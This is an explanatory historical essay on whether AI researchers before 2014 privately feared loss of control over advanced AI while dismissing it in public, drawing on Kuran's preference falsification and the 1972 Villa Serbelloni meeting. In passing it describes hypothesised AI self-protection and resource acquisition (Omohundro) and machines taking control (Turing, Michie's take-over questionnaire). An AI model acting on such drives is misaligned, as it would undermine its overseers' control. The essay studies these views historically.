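# Public dismissal and private concern about AI control risk among AI researchers before 2014

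## The question and what would answer it

Control risk is the risk that people lose control of artificial intelligence (AI) systems more capable than themselves, with very bad results. Discussion of it usually starts from human-level AI, a machine that can do about everything a human mind can do, although each survey on the subject defines it differently. In the 1960s, I. J. Good, a British mathematician who worked on some of the first computers, reasoned that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that outdid every human at intellectual work could also design better machines than humans can. He called the rapid growth in machine ability that would follow an "intelligence explosion". *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a May 2015 Slate Star Codex blog post that collected statements of concern by well-known computer scientists, includes Good's passage.

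Before 2014 the AI research field appeared to agree that control risk was not a serious worry. The blogger Scott Alexander recalled that around 2007 most people told him to come back when someone other than internet crackpots believed in it. But in January 2015 many researchers signed an open letter, and others estimated the risk in a 2016 survey. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, also reported that senior colleagues who had never voiced concern in public were taking the matter seriously in private. Some people have concluded from this that the field's agreement before 2014 was partly a public posture, and that many researchers were worried but did not say so.

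That claim is about what researchers believed, which cannot be observed directly. The surviving evidence is what they said and wrote, how they answered surveys, and what they signed, and each of these could reflect several different beliefs.

### What a dismissal denies

A dismissal is a statement that control risk is unreal, negligible or too distant to deserve attention. Someone who dismisses the risk may be denying that human-level AI is possible, that it is near, or that it would be dangerous.

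The 2015 post has an example of each. David McAllester, a computer scientist in Chicago, complained on his blog that most academics in computer science dismiss any talk of real success in AI. Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, called questions about runaway machine intelligence "so far out that we can write science fiction about it", which is a claim about timing. An expert quoted by Ramez Naam on the blog Marginal Revolution assumed that computers would be smart but denied that they would be dangerous, arguing that they won't create their own goals. Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) makes the same division in a much longer catalogue of objections, with separate entries for "Too Far", "Superintelligence is Impossible" and "Superintelligence Would (Probably) Not Be Catastrophic". Yampolskiy thinks the objectors are wrong and likens some of them to climate-change deniers,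 but his categories are useful whether or not he is right about that.

People combine these denials in different ways. When asked to clarify, LeCun added that even a very unlikely and very distant risk called for thought and guidelines. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft doubted that present systems could ever lead to a machine takeover, but still held that a small chance justified some effort. McAllester expected the early stages of human-level AI to be safe and the later ones dangerous, and refused to guess at dates.

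A private belief contradicts a public dismissal only if both are about the same thing, so private concern alone doesn't show that a researcher was posturing. Suppose a researcher told a newspaper in 2005 that human-level AI was a century off, and told a friend over dinner that it would be dangerous when it came. She didn't mention her worry to the newspaper, but she didn't lie to it either, because the two statements are compatible.

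### Four explanations of one record

*Sincere scepticism* is the explanation that researchers dismissed control risk because they believed it was small or remote. This is plausible because people who struggle every day to get a program to work have little reason to fear that it will become too capable.

*Hidden concern* is the explanation that a substantial share of researchers were worried but kept quiet or said the opposite. There is some evidence that speaking up carried a professional risk. Andrew Davison, a professor of robot vision at Imperial College London, introduced his own worries on his website with "At the risk of going out on a limb in the proper scientific circles". This is evidence of the risk, but he spoke publicly anyway, so he isn't an example of hidden concern. Yampolskiy adds that careers, funding and prestige in AI depend on unobstructed development, and that some senior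 researchers, on seeing a paper about deliberately malevolent AI, contacted the people who wrote it to express concern about its effect on funding. The anecdote doesn't show what those researchers thought about control risk itself, since a sincere sceptic could have made the same complaint.

The *unexamined question* explanation is that most researchers had no considered view to hide when they spoke publicly. Yampolskiy points out that AI researchers mostly specialize in one branch, such as computer vision or knowledge representation, and that many people who comment on AI safety seem not to know its literature. Alexander likewise saw little sign in 2015 that most researchers with opinions understood the argument about a sudden takeoff. Both men advocate concern about AI risk, and advocates easily mistake disagreement for ignorance. But a specialist in parsing or robot arms could certainly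 have gone a whole career without anyone asking about the risk.

*Later change of mind* is the explanation that researchers became concerned around 2012 to 2015 because of new results and new arguments. Researchers do change their minds for such reasons, though not always in those years. Davison dated his own change to 2006 and credited both his reading and the progress he saw in his field.

All four can be true of different people at once, or of one person at different times. A researcher might never have thought about the matter in 1990, sincerely dismissed it in 2000, begun to worry in 2012 and said so only in 2015. The useful question is therefore how common each was, and anyone who argues for hidden concern is claiming that its share was large.

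### Preference falsification

The economist Timur Kuran developed the theory that best fits hidden concern, though he was writing about revolutions. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) asked why the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions surprised nearly everyone, including their leaders. He distinguished a person's private preference, which she would express in a secret ballot, from her public preference, which she conveys to others. His later book, as quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*, defines preference falsification as "the selection of a public preference that differs from one's private preference."

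Kuran's model is short. Put every possible position on a scale from 0 (the status quo) to 1 (the opposition's programme). A person with private position *x* chooses the public position *y* that makes this sum as large as possible:

V(*y* | *x*) = R(*y*) + N(*y* | *x*)

R is reputation, meaning the rewards and punishments for taking a side. It rises as that side gains supporters. N is integrity, and it shrinks as the gap between *x* and *y* grows. People falsify when the gain in R exceeds the loss in N. The model leaves out the benefit of changing society because one person's voice is too small to change it.

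Since R depends on how many people take each side, everyone's choice depends on what they expect others to do. In one of Kuran's worked cases, the tipping point is 20 percent. If people expect fewer than that to side with the opposition, its support falls to zero, and if they expect more, its support grows until it is unanimous. In another case, a fifth of the population privately holds the most extreme opposition view, yet nobody expresses opposition publicly. Private opinion can therefore change a lot without any visible sign. Kuran had already noted in *Chameleon voters and public choice* (1987) that a policy few people favour in private can have strong public support.

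Applying this to AI takes care, because Kuran wrote about what people want, whereas views on control risk are judgements about a question of fact. The penalties also differ, since computer scientists were not watched by secret police and most could expect nothing worse than ridicule or a lost grant. But a small penalty is enough to silence someone who loses little by keeping quiet, such as a researcher with a mild worry about a remote event.

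It is also hard to infer from researchers' later views whether they had concealed concern. As Ross and Wang explain in *Modelling conditionally respected social norms* (2025), Kuran infers concealment from the speed of a reversal, reasoning that opinion that flips within months was probably hidden beforehand. That inference is weak for AI because a striking new result reaches the whole research field within weeks and could change many honest minds at about the same time. Ross and Wang also describe a process in which people who keep stating a false view come to hold it. Some researchers' hidden concern may have turned into sincere scepticism that way, leaving them with nothing to confess later.

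### Pluralistic ignorance

A group is in pluralistic ignorance when its members systematically misjudge what the others think. The social psychologist Floyd Allport and his student Daniel Katz introduced the term in print in 1931. The review *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023) recounts Katz's survey of American college students, in which most White fraternity members said they had no personal objection to admitting racial minorities, yet most consistently voted to exclude them. The majority favoured admission but believed they were the minority.

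Groups can get into this state in more than one way. In a lecture, baffled students keep their hands down for fear of looking stupid, and each takes the others' stillness as a sign that they understand. These students can all see one another but misread what they see. In large groups, the error more often comes from hearing an unrepresentative sample of views. Among prison guards and prisoners, those with the most hardline views were the most likely to see themselves as spokespersons, and the rest came to think their peers were harsher than they really were. Something similar may have happened in AI. Alexander complained that press articles on what "real" AI researchers thought kept quoting the same few people, including LeCun and Andrew Ng. If journalists chose their experts in the same way before 2014, researchers who read the press coverage were learning about their colleagues' views from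 a poor sample.

*A century of pluralistic ignorance* also notes that people who speak for a group often give the group's position without any sense of pretending, which makes it harder to sort public statements into honest and dishonest. In one study, few schoolteachers favoured strict control of pupils, but most thought their colleagues did, which the researchers attributed to teachers presenting a united front. An AI professor speaking to a reporter on behalf of "the field" may have been doing something similar.

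Preference falsification requires a private belief and a reason to fear stating it. For pluralistic ignorance to explain why a worried field stayed silent, researchers must also have been mistaken about what their colleagues believed. Falsification can occur without that mistake. A researcher may know that half her department shares her fears and still say nothing where a funding agency can hear. Publishing a poll would correct mistaken beliefs about colleagues, but it would not change how the agency might react. If researchers had not examined the question, they had no private belief to hide, and neither mechanism explains their silence.

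### Three invented fields

A made-up example shows how little the public record settles. Three research fields each have 100 people at some date before 2014. In each field, ten researchers have publicly dismissed control risk and the other ninety have said nothing publicly about it. Their private beliefs are as follows.

| Field (all numbers invented) | Sceptical | Worried | No considered view |
|---|---|---|---|
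| Sceptical field | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Worried field | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| Incurious field | 10 | 5 | 85 |

In the sceptical and incurious fields, all ten speakers believe what they say in public. The public consensus is insincere only in the worried field, where six of the ten do not believe what they say.

An anonymous poll that everyone answers, with a box for "no considered view", would reproduce the table and settle the matter. A second question could ask how many colleagues are worried. If the worried researchers in the worried field guess ten, they are in pluralistic ignorance; if they guess sixty, they know their colleagues' views and something else is keeping them quiet. Real polls are rarely this good. Without the "no considered view" box, the 85 people in the incurious field who would have ticked it have to guess. If 35 of them tick "worried", the poll shows 40 worried researchers in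 a field where only five had a worry to hide. Low turnout can also distort the result. If only 20 people in the sceptical field reply, including all ten of the worried because the subject interests them, the poll shows 50 percent worried when the true figure is 10 percent. This is non-response bias, the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ from those who do not.

In a *closed meeting*, the press is absent but people still speak in front of their colleagues. Suppose each field sends 20 people, in proportion to the views its members hold. The sceptical field sends 18 sceptics and two worriers, who argue, and the minutes record mostly sceptical views. The worried field sends 12 worriers and eight sceptics, and the result depends on who talks first. If two or three admit to worry, others may follow and the mood shifts towards worry; if nobody does, the minutes look just like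 those of the sceptical field. The incurious field sends 17 people who have never thought about the risk and who make up their minds during the meeting. The arguments they hear may also shift the mood towards worry. A reader of the minutes would have to know whether people were reporting an old worry or forming a new one to tell this shift from the worried field's.

Suppose that five years later an *open letter* circulates and worried researchers sign it. If nothing else has changed, it collects ten signatures in the sceptical field, 60 in the worried field and five in the incurious one, which distinguishes the fields. But suppose instead that machines have improved greatly and someone has written a persuasive book, and that 50 of the sceptics and 55 of the incurious have changed their minds. The letter then has 60 signatures in each field. Someone who has only the letter and the ten old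 dismissals cannot tell whether a field's researchers stopped hiding their opinion, changed it, or had only just formed one.

### Why earlier evidence weighs more

Asking the signatories what they used to think would be a poor way to fill the gap, for reasons Kuran explains. After a revolution it is safer to have opposed the old regime, and many people "turn the clock back" on when they lost faith in it. Those who served the fallen government have a strong incentive to say that they did so only from fear. The same distortion occurs after ordinary elections, when more people claim to have voted for the winner than did.

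Recollections can be wrong without being dishonest. Kuran cites experiments by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff in which people who had learned how something turned out overestimated what they had known beforehand. Training reduced the error but didn't remove it. A researcher who watched AI improve rapidly after 2012 may remember a passing thought from 2005 as unease. Once concern is respectable, it is also more comfortable to remember having been quietly worried than having been wrong. Both pressures will tend to make recollections overstate private concern, though a researcher who is proud of his scepticism could understate it.

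Kuran's model of good practice is Alexis de Tocqueville, who based his history of the French Revolution almost entirely on documents from before 1789, such as minutes of assemblies, instructions to deputies, and confidential government files. When Tocqueville used a later source, he checked it for discrepancies with the earlier ones, and he found that French people of all backgrounds had tried to conceal what they used to think.

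The best evidence dates from before 2014 and comes from settings where researchers risked little by being candid, such as anonymous questionnaires and, with more reservations, the records of closed meetings. A newspaper interview from 2005 is free of hindsight, but a worried researcher with something to lose would have been least candid there. A recollection from 2016 is most convincing when a paper, a letter or a set of minutes from the earlier period supports it.

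## What AI researchers said in public before 2014

Public statements are where a worried researcher would have been least candid, but they do show exactly what people denied.

### The dismissals

In 2001 Alon Halevy, a computer scientist at the University of Washington and an editor of the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, told a reporter that he was "not concerned at all about AI being friendly or not." "Friendly AI" was the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for AI whose design makes it safe for people. Halevy said that building anything reasonably intelligent was such an enormous challenge that friendliness would be "relatively easy to solve". He didn't deny that human-level AI was possible or claim that an unfriendly one would be harmless. Yampolskiy lists this attitude in his catalogue of objections as "So Easy it will be Solved Automatically". Halevy had little to base his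 judgement on, since hardly anyone had worked on friendliness in 2001, but underestimating the problem doesn't mean he was hiding a fear of it.

A larger batch of statements came in June 2008, when *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of a large professional association of engineers, published a special report on the singularity. This is a popular name for the point at which machines become more intelligent than people and start designing their own successors. Zorpette, Horgan and other contributors to *The Singularity* (2008) were mostly hostile to the idea. (Andy Ross's abridgement of the report, which supplies the wording here, may differ in places from the printed magazine.)

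The report is weaker evidence about AI researchers' views than it looks. The editors printed short answers from ten "tech luminaries", but only two of them, Douglas Hofstadter and Jeff Hawkins, worked on machine intelligence. The others included Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the investor Esther Dyson. Moore called himself a sceptic and said he didn't know why he felt that way. Of the people who wrote the longer essays, only Rodney Brooks built intelligent machines for a living.

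Brooks was a professor at MIT and chief technical officer of the robot maker iRobot. He fully expected human-level AI, though he strongly suspected that it wouldn't arrive before 2030. He thought such a machine would need the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old, and that getting there might take 10 years or 100. He also expected machines to improve gradually. In the magazine's abstract of his essay, *I, Rodney Brooks, am a robot* (2008), he rejected the idea of a sudden "big bang".

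Brooks was unusual in directly denying control risk and giving an argument for his view. "We need not fear our machines," he wrote, because people will put the same technologies into their own heads and bodies and so stay a step ahead. The argument isn't strong, because it depends on brain implants keeping pace with AI. In the same issue, Horgan reported that surgeons still had to insert electrodes through holes in the skull and that, according to one specialist, nobody had any idea how the brain encodes memories.

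Hofstadter, who modelled mental processes on computers at Indiana University, doubted that the singularity would happen "in the next couple of centuries". But he added that the consequences would be enormous, since humans would no longer be the highest form of sentient being on the planet. He was blunter in an interview that Slashdot readers discussed that month under the title *Douglas Hofstadter Looks At the Future* (2008). He said that the future predicted by Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and best-known champion of the singularity, "certainly would spell the end of human life", and that he preferred to live among computers that were "still very very stupid".

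Hawkins, whose company Numenta was developing a computer memory system modelled on the human neocortex, expected that machines would become more intelligent than humans, perhaps soon. He rejected only the idea of an intelligence explosion, arguing that exponential growth consumes resources exponentially and so always reaches a limit. He didn't discuss whether people would be able to control the machines.

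The magazine also printed a chart that sorted well-known people by their attitude to the singularity. Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher who worked on AI control risk, complained that it marked him as a "true believer" who expected the singularity within 30 years. The chart also correctly quoted him as giving superintelligence less than a 50 percent chance by 2033, so a tally based on its labels would have misclassified him.

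In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the technologist Mark Greaves argued in *Technology Review* that a "complexity brake" would slow progress towards human-level AI, however fast computers became. The Imperial College roboticist Andrew Davison noted at the time in *Singularity Indicators* (2008–2012), his running public list of such indicators, that Allen and Greaves only thought people would still be waiting for super-human AI in 100 years, and never argued that it wasn't on its way.

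The other came on 30 January 2013, when Dechter (2013), in *Is AI scary?*, replied on a research group's blog to the philosopher Huw Price. Price had argued in the *New York Times* that the possible danger made the singularity important whether or not it was likely. Dechter wrote that he was "not remotely worried about this." He had spent many months trying to create an AI algorithm and felt that his "pessimism" was informed. By pessimism he seems to have meant doubt that AI would succeed. He chose not to give his reasons, so it's hard to tell whether he thought dangerous machines were impossible or just remote.

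| | Is human-level AI possible? | Is it near? | Is it dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halevy, 2001 | Not denied | Enormous challenges remain | Easy to make safe |
| Brooks, 2008 | Yes | Not before 2030 | No, people will merge with machines |
| Hofstadter, 2008 | Perhaps | Not for centuries | Yes |
| Hawkins, 2008 | Yes | Perhaps | Denied only runaway growth |
| Allen and Greaves, 2011 | Yes | Not within 100 years | Not discussed |
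| Dechter, 2013 | Unclear | Apparently not | "Not remotely worried" |

None of these people flatly denied that human-level AI was possible. Good (1962) recalled in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* that in the 1940s, when engineers were building the first flexible electronic computers, most scientists "denied the feasibility" of intelligent machinery and liked to repeat that a computer does only what its programmers tell it to do. By 2008 the usual objection was that human-level AI was far away.

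If Brooks privately believed that intelligent machines would be dangerous, he misled his readers. The same may be true of Halevy. But Hawkins, Allen and Greaves could have believed it without contradicting anything they published, and Hofstadter said it openly.

### Silence

Six dismissals in a dozen years is a small number, and reporters tended to go back to the same people. Much of what the public heard from AI researchers on this subject in those years came from one roboticist, Brooks. He gave the keynote at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco in September 2007. In February 2008, he was one of five people The Futurist interviewed in *The AI Chasers* about when human-level AI might emerge and how worried to be about killer robots. His *IEEE Spectrum* essay appeared four months later.

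By a rough calculation, less than 2 percent of AI researchers said anything on the subject in public. About 1,200 universities used the textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, according to Slate Star Codex, so the field had at least 1,200 members if each university had just one person teaching AI. The sceptics in the table and the researchers who spoke openly about the prospect or the risk total about twenty. A thorough search of old newspapers would find more, but even if it found five times as many, more than 90 percent of the field would have said nothing in public.

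People who remember the field as united in dismissing AI control risk may be remembering a few confident dismissals and a great many researchers who said nothing, which is not the same as dismissing it. In July 2011, after watching *Plug and Pray*, a documentary about robotics, Davison wrote in *Singularity Indicators* that the researchers in it were "apparently not thinking much about the long-term implications of their work", and he recognised the same habit in his own profession. Russell had formed a similar impression of AI researchers by 1994. Both men took the subject seriously and would have welcomed colleagues who did too. Their testimony gives some support to the explanation that most researchers had not examined the question, but neither man could have distinguished a colleague who hid a worry from one who had none.

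### Researchers who spoke openly

A few researchers did talk in public about machines overtaking people. Some of them were looking forward to it.

In 1951 Alan Turing said that once machines could think they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control." He presented this as a likely consequence, alongside jokes about intellectuals who feared for their jobs, and didn't propose to do anything about it.

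In his 1962 essay, I. J. Good was cheerful about the prospect of machines designing better machines. He imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, educating it, teaching it how it was made and asking it to design a better one. An "explosive development in science" would follow. He saw a danger that rival machines would come into conflict, so he wanted a single one under the control of the United Nations. If America and Russia each built one first, he expected the two machines to meet at a summit conference and decide to join together. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978, and he thought it would be "cheap at the price." By the mid-1960s Good had recognized the control problem, though he raised it as a condition on a hopeful prediction. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was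 "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, was the most enthusiastic of these researchers. In 1988 he projected that hardware with roughly human levels of performance would be available by 2010. In his later book *Robot*, he predicted that machines would reach human level in 2040 and overtake humans in 2050. According to the publisher's description, he welcomed robots as humanity's "evolutionary heirs". In one undated remark he acknowledged "a finite chance" that the robots would eat us. But he expected people to lose control and didn't mind, so he is not an example of public or private concern.

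The clearest warnings came in 2008. Steve Omohundro, a former computer science professor at the University of Illinois, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that advanced AI systems of almost any design would tend towards certain kinds of behaviour, such as protecting themselves and acquiring resources. Designers therefore couldn't assume that a system with a harmless goal would act harmlessly. He called it essential to understand these drives and thought that the issue might soon become critical. The same year Shane Legg ended his doctoral thesis, *Machine Superintelligence*, by observing that a superintelligent machine would come close to "absolute power", and that careful preparation might "avert disaster" and bring great prosperity. (Legg later answered Alexander Kruel's interview questions on the subject as well.)

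Marcus Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, both prominent machine learning theorists, published forecasts in 2012. Hutter thought a technological explosion might happen this century, and pictured a virtual society of agents that compete for computing resources and grow more intelligent through evolutionary pressure. He wrote that even early in such a society, the value of an individual life would suddenly drop, "with drastic consequences". He treated this as something to study. Schmidhuber argued in the collection *Singularity Hypotheses* that an intelligence explosion would arrive within decades if trends continued. According to the quotations on Slate Star Codex, he called worries about the risk "reasonable" only later, when asked about Russell's concerns.

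Joseph Weizenbaum, a founder of the field who appears in *Plug and Pray*, also worried about what such machines would mean for people and wanted researchers to stop working on potentially dangerous projects. In a study of the reliability of AI predictions, Armstrong and his co-authors listed a 1984 text by Marvin Minsky, another founder, among writings that argued AI could be extremely dangerous.

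The most widely distributed example was in the standard textbook, Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, whose first edition has a section near the end called "What if we do succeed?" Russell told Quanta Magazine in *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015) that he included it because people in AI "weren't really thinking about that very much." Russell and Norvig went further in the third edition (2010), where they listed the end of the human race among the possible results of success in AI and discussed Yudkowsky's proposal that designers should build friendliness in from the start.

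For two decades before 2014, students could find the question in an assigned textbook. That makes it hard to argue that the subject was taboo, but it doesn't show that many people thought about it, because a short section near the end of a very long book is easy to skip.

### Alexander's list

Scott Alexander compiled his list of concerned researchers in May 2015 because journalists kept writing that no real AI expert was worried. His criteria for eminence were strict. He included only full professors at good universities with many highly cited papers, and well-respected industry scientists. His criterion for opinion was looser, requiring several strong statements in favour of "some kind of view about a near-term singularity and/or extreme risk". Moravec therefore qualified because he expected the singularity, even though he was delighted by it.

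The Slate Star Codex list includes twelve people, and Alexander gives about nineteen statements by them or descriptions of their views. He doesn't date most of them. By a rough count, ten are from before 2014, six are from 2014 or 2015, and three are hard to date.

Nine of the twelve people have at least one passage from before 2014, and Russell, Murray Shanahan and Richard Sutton have none. Alexander quotes Sutton from a conference in January 2015 and describes Shanahan's views from the advance publicity for a book due out that August. For Russell, Alexander left out the best early evidence, the textbook section. He also ended his quotation from Good just before the condition about control, the part that best supports his case.

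Few of the nine gave a warning. Legg and Omohundro clearly did. Davison wrote, more mildly, that he was "definitely not in the super-optimistic camp". David McAllester told a newspaper that machines designing smarter machines would be an "incredibly dangerous scenario", but Alexander doesn't date the remark. McAllester also discussed the singularity around the time of a 2009 panel, though he doesn't call it dangerous in the account Alexander quotes. The others with early passages made predictions or welcomed the prospect.

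None of this matters much for Alexander's purpose, which was to refute the claim that no serious AI researcher was concerned. A handful of names is enough for that. The list is less useful as evidence about the whole field before 2014, because he picked names that fit and didn't say how many researchers he had considered. But he had help from people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Future of Life Institute, two organisations whose work included finding eminent allies. If they could supply only a few clear warnings from before 2014, open concern among senior AI researchers was probably rare. They did miss some names, and Alexander noted at the end that he should look into Minsky and the computer scientist Edward Fredkin.

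Everyone on the list had spoken publicly by the time he compiled it, so his quotations can't show how many others were worried and kept quiet. Of these, only Russell's report about his senior colleagues is relevant to that question.

### What speaking cost

Researchers would have had reason to hide their concern only if voicing it had negative consequences. Davison's remark that he was going out on a limb among proper scientists is good evidence that he expected some, because he wrote it at the time and had nothing to gain from exaggerating. He added, with an exclamation mark, that he hoped he was one of them, which suggests that he expected some teasing.

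In the 2008 special report, Zorpette and Horgan called the singularity "the rapture of the geeks" and "the rapture for nerds", and Horgan quoted a neurobiologist who thought claims about uploading minds were "pretty much crap." Most of this mockery was aimed at people who hoped to live forever inside computers, but a researcher who wanted to raise control risk had to use much of the same vocabulary and could easily be taken for one of them. Yampolskiy collected a long list of harsher insults for people who worry about AI, such as "megalomaniacal" and "quasi-sociopathic". Those two came from a 2016 talk by Maciej Ceglowski, a web developer, so they don't show what an AI professor faced in 2005.

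The memory of failed predictions probably did more to keep people quiet. In January 1997, the month in which the fictional computer HAL became operational in Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2001*, the Los Angeles Times reported in *2001 Is Near, but 'Hal' Is Not* that AI had not fulfilled its promise. In 2013 Yann LeCun wrote that hype "killed AI four times in the last five decades", and a *Slate* journalist who quoted him explained that disappointed expectations often lead to harsh cuts in research budgets. Anyone who warned about machines more capable than people was also predicting that such machines would come, and earlier predictions of that kind, such as Good's for 1978, had failed and embarrassed the field.

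This pressure was real, but it is only weak evidence that researchers hid their concern. It discouraged all talk about human-level AI, and an enthusiast like Moravec was as exposed to it as a worrier like Legg. It also gave sincere sceptics a reason to speak up, since they wanted to protect the field from another round of inflated hopes. LeCun's complaint is what one would expect if he thought the claims were false.

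In a conversation that Open Philanthropy (2013) recorded in October 2013, MIRI reported that its technical research had gained much more "traction" with academics than its strategy research. Academics may have considered mathematics respectable and forecasting disreputable, or they may simply have preferred mathematics.

Researchers who did speak publicly suffered no visible harm to their careers. Moravec wrote the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* article on robotics, and Scientific American published his forecast of robots that rival human intelligence by 2050 in *Rise of the Robots* (2008). Legg put his warning in his doctoral thesis, on which a young researcher's career depends. He then joined a well-regarded neuroscience unit in London and co-founded DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014 for about $500 million. Hutter became a professor at the Australian National University. Terry Winograd,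 a Stanford professor, publicly recommended *Singularity Hypotheses* to artificial intelligence researchers. Appearing with the movement's organisers did no visible harm either. Lamis (2007), in *Rodney Brooks Keynote at Singularity Summit*, reported that Brooks spoke at an event hosted by the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, as MIRI was then called, and that the previous year's summit had been at Stanford.

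This evidence is biased. Alexander chose eminent people, so his list wouldn't include a researcher who had spoken out and lost a job. Legg's surroundings were also unusually sympathetic, since Hutter had worked at the same Swiss institute. A student elsewhere might have received worse advice. Still, the sources contain several expectations of embarrassment but no named researcher who lost a post or a grant for voicing the concern before 2014. Fear of embarrassment might silence someone with a faint worry, but it is harder to believe that it silenced many people who thought their own work might end in catastrophe.

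In July 2009 the head of Oxford's Robotics Research Group, Sir Mike Brady, alerted its current and former members to a newspaper article about the singularity. In *Singularity Indicators*, Davison took this as a sign that thinking about such ideas was "really becoming mainstream." The next year his reading group planned to discuss a philosophy paper on the subject. By 2015 Davison was running a robotics laboratory named after Dyson.

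Davison also suspected that one colleague, Brooks, was publicly hiding what he really thought. After reading the 2008 special report, Davison wrote that Brooks "seems to want to appear wary" but agreed with Kurzweil on the details, such as accelerating change and the merging of people with machines. This is the closest the public record comes to an accusation of posturing made at the time. But Brooks had published those details along with his wariness, and Davison thought he was playing down his agreement with an optimist. Brooks had been bolder in the 1990s. According to Afflictor's *We Cannot Possibly Imagine What It Will Be Like*, he said in a 1997 documentary that a world of intelligent machines might not need humans, and later backed away from the remark.

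In July 2011 Davison gave a short presentation on the singularity at a summit in Berlin, because he was "very keen to know what top roboticists thought". The roboticist Oliver Brock had invited a small group of researchers there to discuss subjects too controversial or speculative for a regular conference. To Davison's surprise, the main view was "highly sceptical that we might be close to super-human AI". The others pointed out that robots still struggled to handle everyday objects, and that faster computers would not supply the missing software.

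The Berlin summit was a good setting for candour. The proceedings, by Brock, Sukhatme and colleagues (2011), include a chapter called "Are we even in the game?", another on the effects of research funding, and Davison's on the singularity. One participant praised the "honest introspection". The organisers of a successor meeting, described in the Oxford Robotics Institute's *The Oxford Summit on Robotics*, wanted the same informality, free of the usual pressures of professional meetings. People in Berlin were willing to question their whole discipline in front of one another, and one of them had just raised the subject. If many had secretly believed that dangerous machines were close, some would probably have admitted it there. Davison recorded scepticism about the timing, but not what anyone thought would happen if the machines did arrive.

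## The closed meeting at Villa Serbelloni in 1972

From 11 to 15 June 1972, ten men held a closed meeting at Villa Serbelloni, on Lake Como in Italy, to discuss the threats that machine intelligence, then another name for AI, might pose to humanity. The Rockefeller Foundation, an American charity, funded and hosted the meeting. Historians know much more about it than about the Berlin discussion, which Davison described in only a few lines, because the organiser and the foundation both kept their papers. Powell (2023) reconstructed the meeting from the archives in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*.

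Donald Michie organised the meeting. He had worked at Bletchley Park during the war with his close friend I. J. Good and now directed Edinburgh University's Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception. His best-known guest was John McCarthy, who had organised the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where the term "artificial intelligence" was introduced. Cordell Green, Alan Robinson and Peter Landin came from universities. Daniel Bobrow and Robert Taylor worked for Xerox, Peter Will for IBM and Takayasu Ito for Mitsubishi Electric. The tenth man, Lord Balfour of Burleigh, was a Bank of Scotland director with a personal interest in the subject. Michie wanted him there as a "lay assessor".

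McCarthy attended the meeting, although Margaret Boden's well-known book *AI: Its Nature and Future* (2016) says he "refused to join them" because he thought it was too soon to speculate. Powell, citing the Rockefeller Foundation's conference papers, replies that he attended as an expert speaker. Boden's mistake could have arisen because McCarthy had told Michie two months earlier that they might be wasting each other's time. Powell makes a small mistake in placing McCarthy at MIT, since he wrote to Michie on the letterhead of Stanford's computer science department.

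The meeting was private, but the foundation would read the participants' conclusions. The villa's director, William Olson, followed events closely enough to complain that a group of "computerologists" badly needed "social anthropologists, political scientists, and philosophers". Michie had picked the guests himself, mostly from among friends and colleagues, so their views can't be used to estimate how common worry was in the field, but they are good evidence of what prominent researchers were willing to discuss without reporters present.

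### How the agenda changed

Michie first discussed the idea with the foundation in August 1970. In April 1971 he promised "some very startling social repercussions" and planned to call the meeting "the social responsibility of the machine intelligence researcher". His agenda consisted entirely of threats: machines might put people out of work, undermine their picture of themselves as intelligent beings, or create military dangers.

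At some point the title became "The Social Implications of Machine Intelligence Research". The British Library's catalogue of Michie's papers uses this wording for a letter in a file from the last week of March 1972. Powell sees the change as a shift from researchers' moral responsibility to consequences, which could be good as well as bad. By the time of the meeting, the group's task included good applications. Green's report afterwards contained roughly as many benefits as risks. The benefits included computer aids for artists and writers, a richer mental life for ordinary people, and a "major (overwhelming) contribution" to understanding the universe.

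The new title is weak evidence by itself, because "social implications" was already a stock phrase. Good had used it for his 1962 essay. The psychologist Richard Gregory, who had helped to found Michie's department, used it for the 1971 paper that Michie sent to the foundation to support his funding request. Under that title, Gregory wrote at length about responsibility, and he argued that nobody could settle the moral questions raised by a machine judge by measuring outcomes. Gregory had left Edinburgh by then and didn't attend. Adding benefits to the title was more significant, because Michie had given no hint in his early letters that the group would look for any.

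Michie also chose the background reading. It included Good's 1966 paper on the first ultraintelligent machine, in which he mentions the "possibility that the human race will become redundant", and a new article by Joseph Weizenbaum arguing against relying on computer scientists to protect the public from computers. The participants were privately discussing concerns that some of their colleagues had already published.

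### The outline and the signed conclusion

Michie gave everyone two copies of a questionnaire, one to fill in on the first day and one on the last. He asked when machines would approximate adult human intelligence, with answers from five to fifty years, and whether the "risk of an ultimate 'take-over'" was significant. Comparing the two sets of answers would show whether people had arrived worried or become worried during the meeting. Powell describes the questions but doesn't report how the ten men answered. Michie later put the same questions to 67 British and American computer scientists.

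She does report the risks in Green's unpublished outline of the discussion:

- people lose freedom as they hand decisions over to machines
- people lose control "through inability to understand complex systems"
- autonomous networks that run cities disregard human values
- machine intelligence provides "aids for political megalomaniacs"
- democracies become tyrannical by using better techniques of "social detection, persuasion and coercion"
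- countries enter into "cut-throat competition" over machine intelligence.

About half of these concern people misusing machines. The losses of freedom and control and the unpredictable city networks come closer to control risk, although a system can be too complex to understand without being more capable than the people who run it. The question about a take-over addressed control risk most directly, and it shows that the group knew of the idea and thought it fit for serious discussion.

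Green also recorded some remedies. The state could monitor access to large databases to guard against megalomaniacs. The group proposed more research on programs that understand other programs, and systems that understand other systems, to guard against loss of control. The outline classed the merging of people with machines into "mixed societies" as "controversial" rather than as a risk or a benefit.

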